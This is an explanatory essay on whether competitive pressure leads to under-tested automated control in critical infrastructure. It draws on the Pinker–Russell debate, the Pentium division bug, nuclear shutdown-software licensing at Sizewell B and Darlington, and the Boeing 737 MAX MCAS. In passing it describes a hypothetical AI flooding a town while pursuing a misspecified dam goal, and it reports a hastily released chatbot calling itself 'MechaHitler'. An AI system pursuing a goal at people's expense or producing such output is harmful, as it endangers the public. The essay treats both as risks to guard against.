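# Does competition lead to under-tested automation in critical infrastructure?

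## The dispute over untested automation, and the terms needed to judge it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy, including electric power, water, transport, finance and communications. Much of it already runs under automated control, meaning that software acts on live equipment or services without a person approving each action. Software shuts down reactors, keeps trains apart and executes stock trades, and no human could do some of these jobs fast enough.

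Engineers test the software that controls critical infrastructure before they rely on it, because its errors can do great harm. People disagree about how far the public can count on them to do this. Some hold that engineers would never hand a power grid or a reactor to an untested machine, so warnings about this describe something that does not happen. Others hold that competition can lead to it, because testing takes time that a rival may not spend, and because the people who ought to object often cannot see what the builders tested. The dispute developed around artificial intelligence (AI), but much of the evidence concerns ordinary software and is older than today's AI.

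### Pinker: engineers test things first

The best-known statement of the confident view comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. His essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, written for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, responds to people who fear that a very capable AI will cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal. In one of their examples, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it to protect the town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without finding out how it works.

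Pinker responds to the stories by describing how engineers actually behave. He says they build technology in small steps, design it to meet several requirements at once, test it before putting it to use, and keep adjusting it afterwards. His evidence is that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99, since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. He complains that writers on AI disaster ignore all this and imagine that engineers will one morning "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines". He is blunter in a podcast debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, transcribed as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He says there that giving an AI a vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first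 would be "self-evidently moronic", and that engineers need no warning against it.

Accident deaths have fallen greatly, and anyone who thinks industrial societies are careless by nature has to explain why. Pinker's explanation is that governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and change designs. Those statistics existed only because people had already died. The decline is therefore good evidence that rich societies learn from their accidents, but much weaker evidence that the first version of a new technology gets enough testing. Some of the credit also goes to governments, which don't have to release products before competitors do.

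### Russell: testing misses things, and confidence proves little

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a leading AI textbook, replied that "we're not even able to test ordinary software systems right now". As an example, he said Intel had tested its Pentium processor on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuitry. The fault was actually in division, but the rest of the story supports his point well.

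Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a new and faster method of dividing. The chip worked out two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one, using a table of 2,048 entries. Five of the entries held a 0 instead of a 2. Calculations that used one of those five came out slightly wrong, which happened for about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. As *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts, Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and the company quietly corrected the circuit. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on prime numbers, noticed wrong answers and told the computer press. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. In December, a week after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel offered replacements to everybody, at a cost of $475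 million.

The Pentium error occurred in one of every nine billion random divisions, so testing a billion of them before the release would probably not have revealed it. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, gives another reason that testing missed it. Testers try to exercise every part of a design that a calculation can reach. If they believe that no calculation can reach a given table entry, they write no test for it, so their tests won't show them if they are wrong. Pratt adds that a proof checked by hand can do harm by making engineers feel that a machine-checked proof would add little. Russell similarly concluded that formal verification, in which a computer proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have caught the error.

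How often the error appeared also depended on the numbers being divided. Intel estimated that an average user would meet it once in 27,000 years. With the same chip, Pratt tried small whole numbers with one millionth subtracted from them, and got an error of at least one part in a million about once every 400 divisions. How much a test reveals about other conditions depends on how similar they are to the conditions tested.

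Russell's example is still a fair answer to "engineers test things first", because Intel did test its processor. But the example concerns a desktop processor rather than a power grid, and Russell did not suggest that a rival had hurried Intel. Russell thinks testing is harder for a machine that acts on the world. Software checks usually concern how a program's inputs relate to its outputs, but the tester of such a machine also has to know how the world will respond.

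Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* answered Pinker's essay by name a year before the debate. A culture of safety, when it works, consists of "people pointing to possible failure modes and finding ways to prevent them", so it is odd to cite that culture as a reason for not raising failure modes. A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong. Russell's example in the debate was a reactor cooled by molten sodium, where somebody has to ask what happens if the sodium meets the water on the turbine side. Pinker accepted this as a description of engineering and said that one should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control of anything. He objected, however, that tales of an AI inducing tumors in people in order to cure cancer are not ordinary failure modes. He may be right about those tales, but a controller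 mishandling a dam or a grid surely is an ordinary failure mode, and Russell and Pinker are closer on infrastructure than they sound.

Russell also told a story to counter the general argument that nobody would be so stupid. Yann LeCun, then a head of AI research at Facebook, had written to him that there was no real risk because only a fool would give a powerful machine the wrong objective and then release it across the world. Russell asked him about choosing what people see based on how much they click on it. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective.

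Russell said the nuclear industry also assured the public that it was perfectly safe and that the experts understood everything, before Chernobyl and Fukushima. He allowed that corruption and cut corners might explain Chernobyl, but said the Japanese industry was sophisticated and concerned with safety, and it failed too. Pinker calls Chernobyl a case of Soviet bungling and points out that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation, not from the reactors. Both accounts can be true, but Russell did not say what the operators of either plant had failed to test, so his examples show only that an industry's confidence is poor evidence of its safety.

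### Narayanan and Kapoor: races happen, and regulation ends them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful version of the optimistic view that includes a theory of competition. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to spread through the economy over decades.

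They expect it to spread slowest where errors can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Driverless cars took more than twenty years because developers could expand each round of trials only as far as safety allowed. They also argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, and that one that takes its instructions too literally will fail at that stage.

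The medical-records company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the checks it was partly "predicting" what doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to explain why institutions are wary of complicated models, but it also counts against their position, because hospitals were using a tool that had been tested under the wrong conditions in a field where mistakes kill.

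They concede that races to the bottom on safety are "historically extremely common across industries", and they list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation. The standard economic explanation is that a firm that saves money on safety keeps the saving, while workers, passengers or neighbors bear much of the cost of the accidents. Customers cannot easily judge safety before they buy, so a careful firm has trouble charging more for its care. The race goes away once regulation makes firms bear the cost through inspections, liability or certification. Their main modern example is driverless cars, where they think the more careful companies have done better in the market.

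Narayanan and Kapoor also describe when market discipline fails. Social media companies competed to show users more recommendations, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the harm. They see two differences from transport. When a vehicle hurts someone, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Transport has also had over a century to develop safety standards, whereas in the early decades of the car people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Market discipline therefore needs traceable harm and existing standards, and infrastructure does not always have either. After a regional blackout, investigators may need months to find out which equipment started it, and if the equipment is of a new kind, there may be no standard that applies to it.

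Their essay makes other exceptions for a firm so large that its collapse would do little for the people it had harmed, for adoption too fast for regulators to keep up with, and for military AI, which they leave out altogether. A remark they make in passing seems more important than any of these. Although they are optimists, they state the worry about competition themselves when they write that, if a person must approve every action an AI takes, the person tends to become a rubber stamp, or else the arrangement "is outcompeted by a less safe solution".

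The fullest reply so far is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress in AI. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. While hospital committees deliberate over sepsis software, 76 percent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Two days before the group began writing, the website X released what the group calls an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. Grok declared itself "MechaHitler" and X briefly took it down, but people continued to ask it for facts afterward.

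Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that figures of this kind confuse access with use, and that most tasks are mundane even in dangerous fields. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, against 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong. The AI Futures Project grants that industrial uses face more barriers, and those uses are most of what matters here. Still, the point about aggressive adopters is especially strong on a shared network, because a careful utility cannot protect itself by its own care alone if its neighbor's equipment can bring down the grid they share.

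### What counts as too little testing

In the sentence "nobody would hand infrastructure to untested machines", "untested" can mean either not tested at all or not tested adequately. It may well be true that nobody would deploy a system with no testing, but that isn't very reassuring, because Intel tested its chip and Epic tested its sepsis tool, and both still had problems. Pinker's argument barely addresses the more important claim that people sometimes put a system in charge after testing it too little or in the wrong conditions.

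The weaker claim needs a definition of "under-tested", or it would cover every accident. A deployment is under-tested if it puts a system in charge of live operations with less checking than the operator's own rules, or the engineering standards of the time, required. A failure alone does not prove that a system was under-tested. The Pentium may not qualify, since Russell says that hardware designers have become more willing to use formal verification partly because of its error. If it does not, the case shows the limits of testing rather than neglect of it.

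IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. *Controlling Risks* (2012), a set of course notes from the U.S. Particle Accelerator School (USPAS), divides the standard's stages into analysis, realization and operation. To illustrate with Pinker's dam, suppose a company wants software to move the gates.

Before engineers build or change a system, they carry out a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways it could cause harm. A level sensor might freeze and keep reporting that the lake is low, a gate might open while people are fishing below, or the link to the control room might drop in a storm. For each hazard, the engineers write down what must happen instead, for instance that the gates never release more than a certain flow, whatever the software commands. Engineers call this requirement a safety function. They then set the required reliability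 level, which is how often that function may fail, given how many people live downstream. According to the IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, hazard analysis determines what the function does, and risk assessment determines how well it has to do it. The *IEC61508 Guide* uses the term "safety integrity" for how well the function has to perform.

The designers then decide how much of the job to trust to the software. Good practice adds independent protection, a separate and usually simpler system that keeps the equipment safe when the main controller is wrong. At the dam, this might be a mechanical stop on the gate. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has guidance for inspectors of sites where a major accident is possible. *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells them to look in detail at any site that relies on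 an electronic safety system as its only means of reducing a risk.

Most of what people usually call testing comes after all this. Engineers run the software against a simulated river, including floods worse than any on record. They also try it on the real gates, with the lake low and a crew standing by. People who did not design the software review the results, often in the form of a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The paperwork described in the HSE guidance includes hazard studies, specifications of the safety requirements, and reports on testing, installation and commissioning. The operator then releases the software in stages, starting with one gate and widening its use only if it works well. Monitoring continues for as long as the software runs, and engineers should return to the hazard analysis when the software is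 changed.

Skipping the early steps seems to do the most damage. The regulator once examined 34 incidents in which control systems had failed, and reissued the study as HSE's *Out of control* (2003), with the comment that its findings remained valid. The trade publication FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown of primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
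|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

In the largest group, nobody had properly worked out what the control system needed to do. Testing is unlikely to find this kind of fault because testers check a system against its specification. If the specification leaves out the frozen sensor, the system can pass its tests and still fail when a sensor freezes. The next largest group, a fifth of the total, arose from changes to systems already in service, which meant the earlier tests no longer applied to the system in use.

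### Four questions for any case

All of these steps take time and money, and customers see almost none of them. This makes it plausible that competition would lead companies to cut back on them, but also hard to show that it did. Four questions help separate the issues.

1. What did the builders or operators leave untested? "They rushed it" is not an answer. The answer should name a condition, a component or a step in the sequence.
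2. What pressure can anyone document? Competitive pressure means a documented fear of losing customers, orders, market position or national standing to a rival by being slower or dearer. Nearly every firm has rivals, so the mere existence of one explains nothing. People also hurry to meet a minister's deadline, or skip a test out of habit.
3. Who could see the gap? Those who must approve, operate or regulate a system may be unable to see how it works or what its makers tested, because it is complex, secret or concealed. The word for this is opacity. Intel knew of its division fault for months before its customers did.
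4. What stopped the failure? It may have been independent protection, an alert operator, a regulator or luck. Sometimes nothing stopped it until the damage was complete.

Good answers to all four questions, for any number of disasters, would not tell us how often such things happen, because well-known failures are chosen for having failed. The regulator's 44 percent is a share of 34 incidents, so it doesn't show what fraction of badly specified control systems ever cause one. Similarly, if haste turned up in every disaster on a list, we would still need to know how many hurried projects turned out fine. A single well-documented case is enough to refute "nobody would", and several may show how under-testing comes about, but they cannot overturn Pinker's 95 percent, because it is a rate that includes uneventful days as well as bad ones.

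## Nuclear reactors: how shutdown software was tested before use

Regulators in Britain and Canada would not let owners rely on software to shut down nuclear reactors until specialists had gone through the code itself. This example is a good starting point for defending Pinker's picture of engineers.

A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and trips the reactor (stops the nuclear reaction) when they indicate that something has gone wrong. It seldom has to act, so engineers rate it by its chance of failing on a demand, which is an occasion when the plant needs it. Owners used to build this logic from hard-wired circuits, but some began moving it into software in the 1980s.

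### Sizewell B

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, an English nuclear plant that entered service in 1995, depends on about 100,000 lines of code. Four sets of equipment monitor the reactor, and any two of them can shut it down. This protects well against a broken component, but not against a programming mistake that all four sets share.

In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the shutdown software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectors wanted proof of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and testing from prototype to finished product. They published these requirements, so outsiders knew what Nuclear Electric had to show. The original reliability target was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands.

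Nuclear Electric reviewed the code, which the American company Westinghouse had supplied, and analysts examined it with MALPAS, a tool that works out mathematically what a program does without running it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls this the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but adds that some of the more complex parts of the code "defied analysis". There were also tests on running equipment. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*, describe a plan to put a representative set of the equipment on a test rig that Rolls-Royce and Associates had developed.

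All this evidence fell short of the target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The tests were intensive, but they did not follow the pattern of real emergencies, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them. The experts had to use their judgment, and they agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000 demands. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the wider plant and concluded that this weaker figure was good enough. It is probably fairest to say that the assessors refused to certify a number they could not defend and then checked whether the plant could do without it, though a critic could say they lowered the target to fit the evidence.

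One reason it could was a second protection system with no software in it. Years earlier, the government had told Parliament that the computer-based system covered all faults and the non-computerised one covered "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The mechanical stop on the dam in the earlier example provided the same kind of independent protection.

Littlewood explains why a simple backup is so useful. Engineers can only estimate how often a complex program will fail, but a very simple circuit might contain no design mistakes. For example, the main system might fail on one demand in 10,000, and the backup might have a one in 100 chance of containing a design mistake. If these two possibilities are independent, the chance of both systems failing on a given demand is one in a million, even if a flawed backup fails whenever the main system does. These figures are only illustrative,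 and the calculation could not apply to the rarer faults at Sizewell B because the backup did not cover them.

An official study group chaired by Littlewood found the work "very expensive in terms of the cost per safety function", given how modest the accepted reliability was (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*). The group wanted designers to think from the start about how they would prove a system safe, and to leave out unnecessary functions. It did not conclude that Nuclear Electric had checked too much.

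### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a protection system fails on a fraction *p* of demands. It passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 99 percent confident that the true figure is below *p*, engineers must run so many tests that a system as bad as *p* would get through them all only 1 percent of the time. For any level of confidence *C*, the condition is:

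(1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small and *C* is 99 percent, *n* is very close to 4.6/*p*. Supporting a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands therefore takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a claim of one per 10,000 takes about 46,000. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and restart the count, because the earlier tests were run on a different program.

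Published accounts differ on how many such tests Sizewell B's software passed. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, give 5,000 simulated demands, while Littlewood appears to say 46,000. The difference matters because 5,000 tests without a failure give more than 99 percent confidence that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, but only about 39 percent confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Littlewood also dates these tests to after the licensing. If that is right, even in this exemplary case the plant was licensed before anyone had measured the software's reliability directly. Bishop and Povyakalo, however, count the tests among the checks the regulator required.

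The formula is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that a simulator must produce conditions that could occur in the plant, and in the same proportions as they would occur there. The Pentium's division fault is an example of what the wrong mix of tests can hide. To get the proportions right, engineers list the events that could call for a shutdown, such as a failed pump or a loss of coolant, estimate how often each will happen, and work out how temperatures and pressures would change afterwards. For the rarest accidents, the estimated frequencies are little more than informed guesses.

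Protection systems are unusually well suited to this kind of testing. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that operators normally reset the system after a trip, so each test can start from the same state, immediately after the last. The results are also easy to check, since every simulated emergency should end in a trip.

A controller that runs all the time has neither advantage, and its engineers have to count hours instead of demands. If it fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*rt*), so 99 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than *r* requires 4.6/*r* hours without a failure. Littlewood gives one failure in a billion hours as the sort of rate required of aircraft flight controls. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 4.6 billion hours, or more than 500,000 years. Testing ten copies in parallel would still take more than 50,000 years.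 The same calculation applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

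They also considered whether engineers could shorten testing by measuring how a program improves as programmers remove faults, then projecting that trend forward. But the faults that remain are the ones that cause failures least often. For one of the programs Butler and Finelli examined, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood adds that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, which no earlier trend could reveal. In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had given the rule of thumb that a system that has run for a given time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing.

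Pinker's advice to test things first therefore works for a shutdown system with a modest reliability target, but testing can't be the only safeguard for a controller that must almost never fail. Confidence in such a controller has to come from other sources, such as a simple backup or an inspection of the code.

### Darlington

In Canada the regulator insisted on inspection. In 1982 Ontario Hydro chose, with the regulator's agreement, to have computers decide when to shut down the reactors at its Darlington station. No Canadian reactor had used computers this way before, so there was no settled procedure for approving them. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* describes two physically separate shutdown systems of different design, which together had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal. By 1987 the regulator had serious concerns about the software.

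Kurt Asmis ran the division that had to decide whether to accept the shutdown software. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, he explains why ordinary engineering tests were not enough to decide this. If a containment building holds when engineers pressurise it to 15 percent above its design load, they know it will also hold at every lower pressure. But software that passes tests on two nearly identical inputs may still fail on an input between them. A comma in place of a semicolon can make a million-line program fail. Asmis calls software testing "purely anecdotal". Installing several copies of a program does not help, because they all repeat the same error, and programmers who write separate versions tend to make similar mistakes.

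The inspectors therefore worked backward from the finished code. They divided the program into sections and described what each section did as a mathematical function, showing which outputs it would produce from which inputs. They set out the functions in tables, using a method that the computer scientist David Parnas had developed, and compared the tables with the requirements until they had shown that every output matched within the allowed tolerances. They did this for all the code in both systems, largely by hand, and Asmis calls the process "manually intensive and exacting".

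The regulator completed the licensing in 1990, about three years after it had raised its concerns. According to *Software certification experience in the Canadian nuclear industry* (2011), it still gave Ontario Hydro a number of years for further work on the systems. After this experience, Asmis and the other regulators expected developers to write the mathematical description before the code.

Darlington supports Pinker's conclusion better than it supports his explanation. The builders did the mathematical inspection late, on software that already existed, because a regulator that could withhold a licence was not satisfied. It was not their habit. Ontario Hydro and Nuclear Electric were also both state-owned at the time and had little reason to fear that a rival would open a reactor first, so their careful practice does not show what happens when owners compete.

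### American reactors in competitive markets

Electricity deregulation in the United States later came close to an experiment on that question. Until the late 1990s, American utilities owned their reactors and charged prices that state regulators set to cover their costs. Then some states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety for quick profit.

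*Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), by the economist Catherine Hausman, compared the two groups using data on 103 reactors. She measured how safety changed at each transferred reactor and subtracted the change over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. This removes national trends and lasting differences between plants. Her five safety measures came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, and she chose them partly because operators would find them hard to hide. The grid's meters, for example, record a sudden loss of power.

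| Safety measure | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |
| Radiation dose, all workers together | −25% | larger fall, imprecise |
| Radiation dose, average worker | −18% | larger fall, imprecise |

The second column of figures adjusts for the transferred reactors running more, which gave accidents more time to happen. Other economists had put the gain in output at about 10 percentage points. The estimates in the first column are rough because fires and shutdowns are rare, but they rule out any large deterioration. For unplanned power changes and enforcement actions, an increase of more than about 6 percent is unlikely. Hausman's published version of the study, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), reached the same conclusion.

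The comparison is good but imperfect. The two groups had similar safety records before the transfers, but the reactors that later changed hands had been producing less power because a few of them had long outages. Those reactors might have recovered without a change of owner.

Hausman's explanation is that safety and profit incentives were aligned. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, with variable costs of about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4 cents for a fossil-fuel steam plant. Because plants that are more expensive to run usually set the market price, a reactor makes a large profit every hour it runs and loses that profit when it stops. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear it themselves. One of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another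 on the company jet to repair a generator.

This is strong evidence against the idea that competition always wears safety down, but it is less relevant to untested software than it first appears. A fault that trips the reactor needlessly costs the owner money that day, so the owner has a strong reason to find it. But the plant loses no income from a fault that would prevent a trip in an emergency until the emergency comes, and only testing or inspection will reveal the fault before then. Hausman acknowledges that her measures might miss risks that do not affect a plant's output and that the NRC does not police.

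Hausman (2014) adds other conditions in a summary for the London School of Economics. She writes that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, that the law limits what owners would pay after one, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. Her mechanism also depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down a plant it considers unsafe.

### Pressure for faster approval

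Britain has kept many of the practices that began with Sizewell B. In March 2024, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visited a German site where engineers were running functional tests on the protection software for Hinkley Point C, a new plant in Somerset. ONR (2024) describes that testing as significant to the plant's safety justification. The consultancy Atkins was also to check the code with MALPAS. *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, in Modern Power Systems, calls this the biggest formal proof yet attempted with the tool. Kuball (2024), in slides from the operator EDF, describes random tests drawn from a model of expected use, which is the method that the arithmetic above requires.

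Maintaining a safety case is harder than producing it. When ONR, the regulator, assessed Sizewell B's latest periodic safety review, it found 12 of 15 areas adequate, including all of the engineering. But ONR (2025) also reports that the operator had not re-examined parts of the safety case as thoroughly as good practice required.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order cites the electricity needs of artificial intelligence and dependence on geopolitical rivals as reasons to build more nuclear plants. This political pressure to move faster comes close to competition for national standing, although it affects the regulator more than any engineer.

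There is a serious case for faster review, because a country without new reactors burns more fossil fuel or pays more for its power. *Expediting Civil Nuclear Power in the UK*, a report by the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that regulators should weigh extreme safety measures at the margin against the benefit of stable, long-term electricity. Some review is also duplicated. Even Littlewood's study group, which was strict, urged national regulators to agree on what evidence they would accept, so that suppliers would know in advance what they had to prove.

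One objection to faster reviews is that they may cut substance as well as duplication. McClenaghan, who directs the Canadian Environmental Law Association, makes this complaint about the hearings on a new reactor at Darlington. One expert told the commissioners that "there are no safety systems to speak of", and McClenaghan calls the gaps in the safety assessments unprecedented in modern Western licensing. This account comes from a campaigning organisation and gives only one side. But the history of the older Darlington station lends the general worry some support, because three years passed there between the regulator's concerns and the licence. A regulator with an 18-month limit can still refuse an application, but it has less time to find the problems that would justify refusal.

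New kinds of control would make the reviewer's job harder. Some developers of very small reactors propose to run them remotely, with few or no operators on site. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear plants, under which scrutiny should increase with a system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Such systems would also need many tests without a failure to show that they are reliable, and if their makers keep retraining them, the count restarts with each new version.

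## Boeing 737 MAX: flight-control software certified during a race with Airbus

Airliners get some of the strictest safety checks of any product, and a regulator must certify each new design before it can carry passengers. But unlike the owners of Sizewell and Darlington, Boeing had a rival that was about to take its customers. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that dates from 1967. Two of the planes crashed within about two years, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that most of the plane's pilots had not been told about pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

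The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its conclusions are harsh, but much of the evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and presentations, which are harder to dismiss.

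### The decision to re-engine the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing played down the threat at first. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He thought the company would probably build a new small airplane toward the end of the decade.

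That spring, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, the New York Times later reported. American had bought only Boeings for more than ten years. In July it ordered 260 Airbus planes, half of them A320neos, and promised to buy 100 737s with new engines if Boeing decided to build them. Boeing announced the new model in August, with commitments for 496 planes. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with about $10 billion for a new airplane.

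Competitive pressure is rarely as well documented as it is for the 737 MAX. But putting new engines on a proven airplane is not unsafe in itself, and Boeing's promise about pilot training probably did more damage than the decision to change the engines.

Pilots who already fly one version of an airliner need extra training before they fly another. The FAA grades this training from Level A, which can be as little as reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots could complete on a computer, sparing airlines the cost of simulator sessions. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have reached almost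 $400 million.

Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX program, told the committee that Level B training was a "design objective". This objective affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a backup airspeed indicator that Boeing already used on its 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Boeing announced in 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided whether they would.

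The program was also under schedule pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that changes have not broken electronics that used to work. The committee did not link this cut to any specific missing test of the software that failed.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits so low to the ground that the MAX's larger engines would not fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. With the engines there, extra thrust could tip an already high nose up further and cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although FAA rules required smooth resistance. Engineers tried small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem.

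Boeing's next solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Sensors on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the large movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot who pulls back on the column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer has turned far enough, the elevators may be unable to raise the nose again.

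The original MCAS design acted only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely encounter, and moved the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On March 30, 2016, a year before certification, Teal and the program's general manager approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

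MCAS used only one of the two sensors on each flight, alternating between them. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software had no second reading to compare it with. A pilot could bring the nose back up with the electric trim switches, which move the stabilizer. But about five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS could push the nose down again, and could keep doing so for as long as the false reading lasted.

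Boeing had built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force tanker. Pilots could stop that version by pulling back on the column. It moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had less power to push the nose down, and took readings from at least two sensors. Sensor damage was a realistic risk. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other hazards had damaged angle-of-attack sensors on American planes.

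### The analysis Boeing did not redo

Aircraft engineers grade each failure by how much harm it could do, and the grade determines how much protection the design needs. The worst grade, "catastrophic", is for failures likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the airplane. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never have a catastrophic result. Boeing gave an unwanted MCAS activation a lower grade, which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

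The lower grade depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would treat the problem as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault in which the motor drives the tail toward the end of its range. FAA guidance assumed pilots would recognize and deal with that fault within four seconds. When Boeing simulated an unwanted activation in November 2012, one pilot, working with a colleague, dealt with it in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic".

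An engineer then asked whether Boeing should use the worst grade, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", but Boeing kept the lower one. Boeing cited the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no record of having shared any of them with the FAA. Two pilots are too few to show how often crews would react slowly, but one slow reaction from a professional test pilot was a good reason to test many more pilots.

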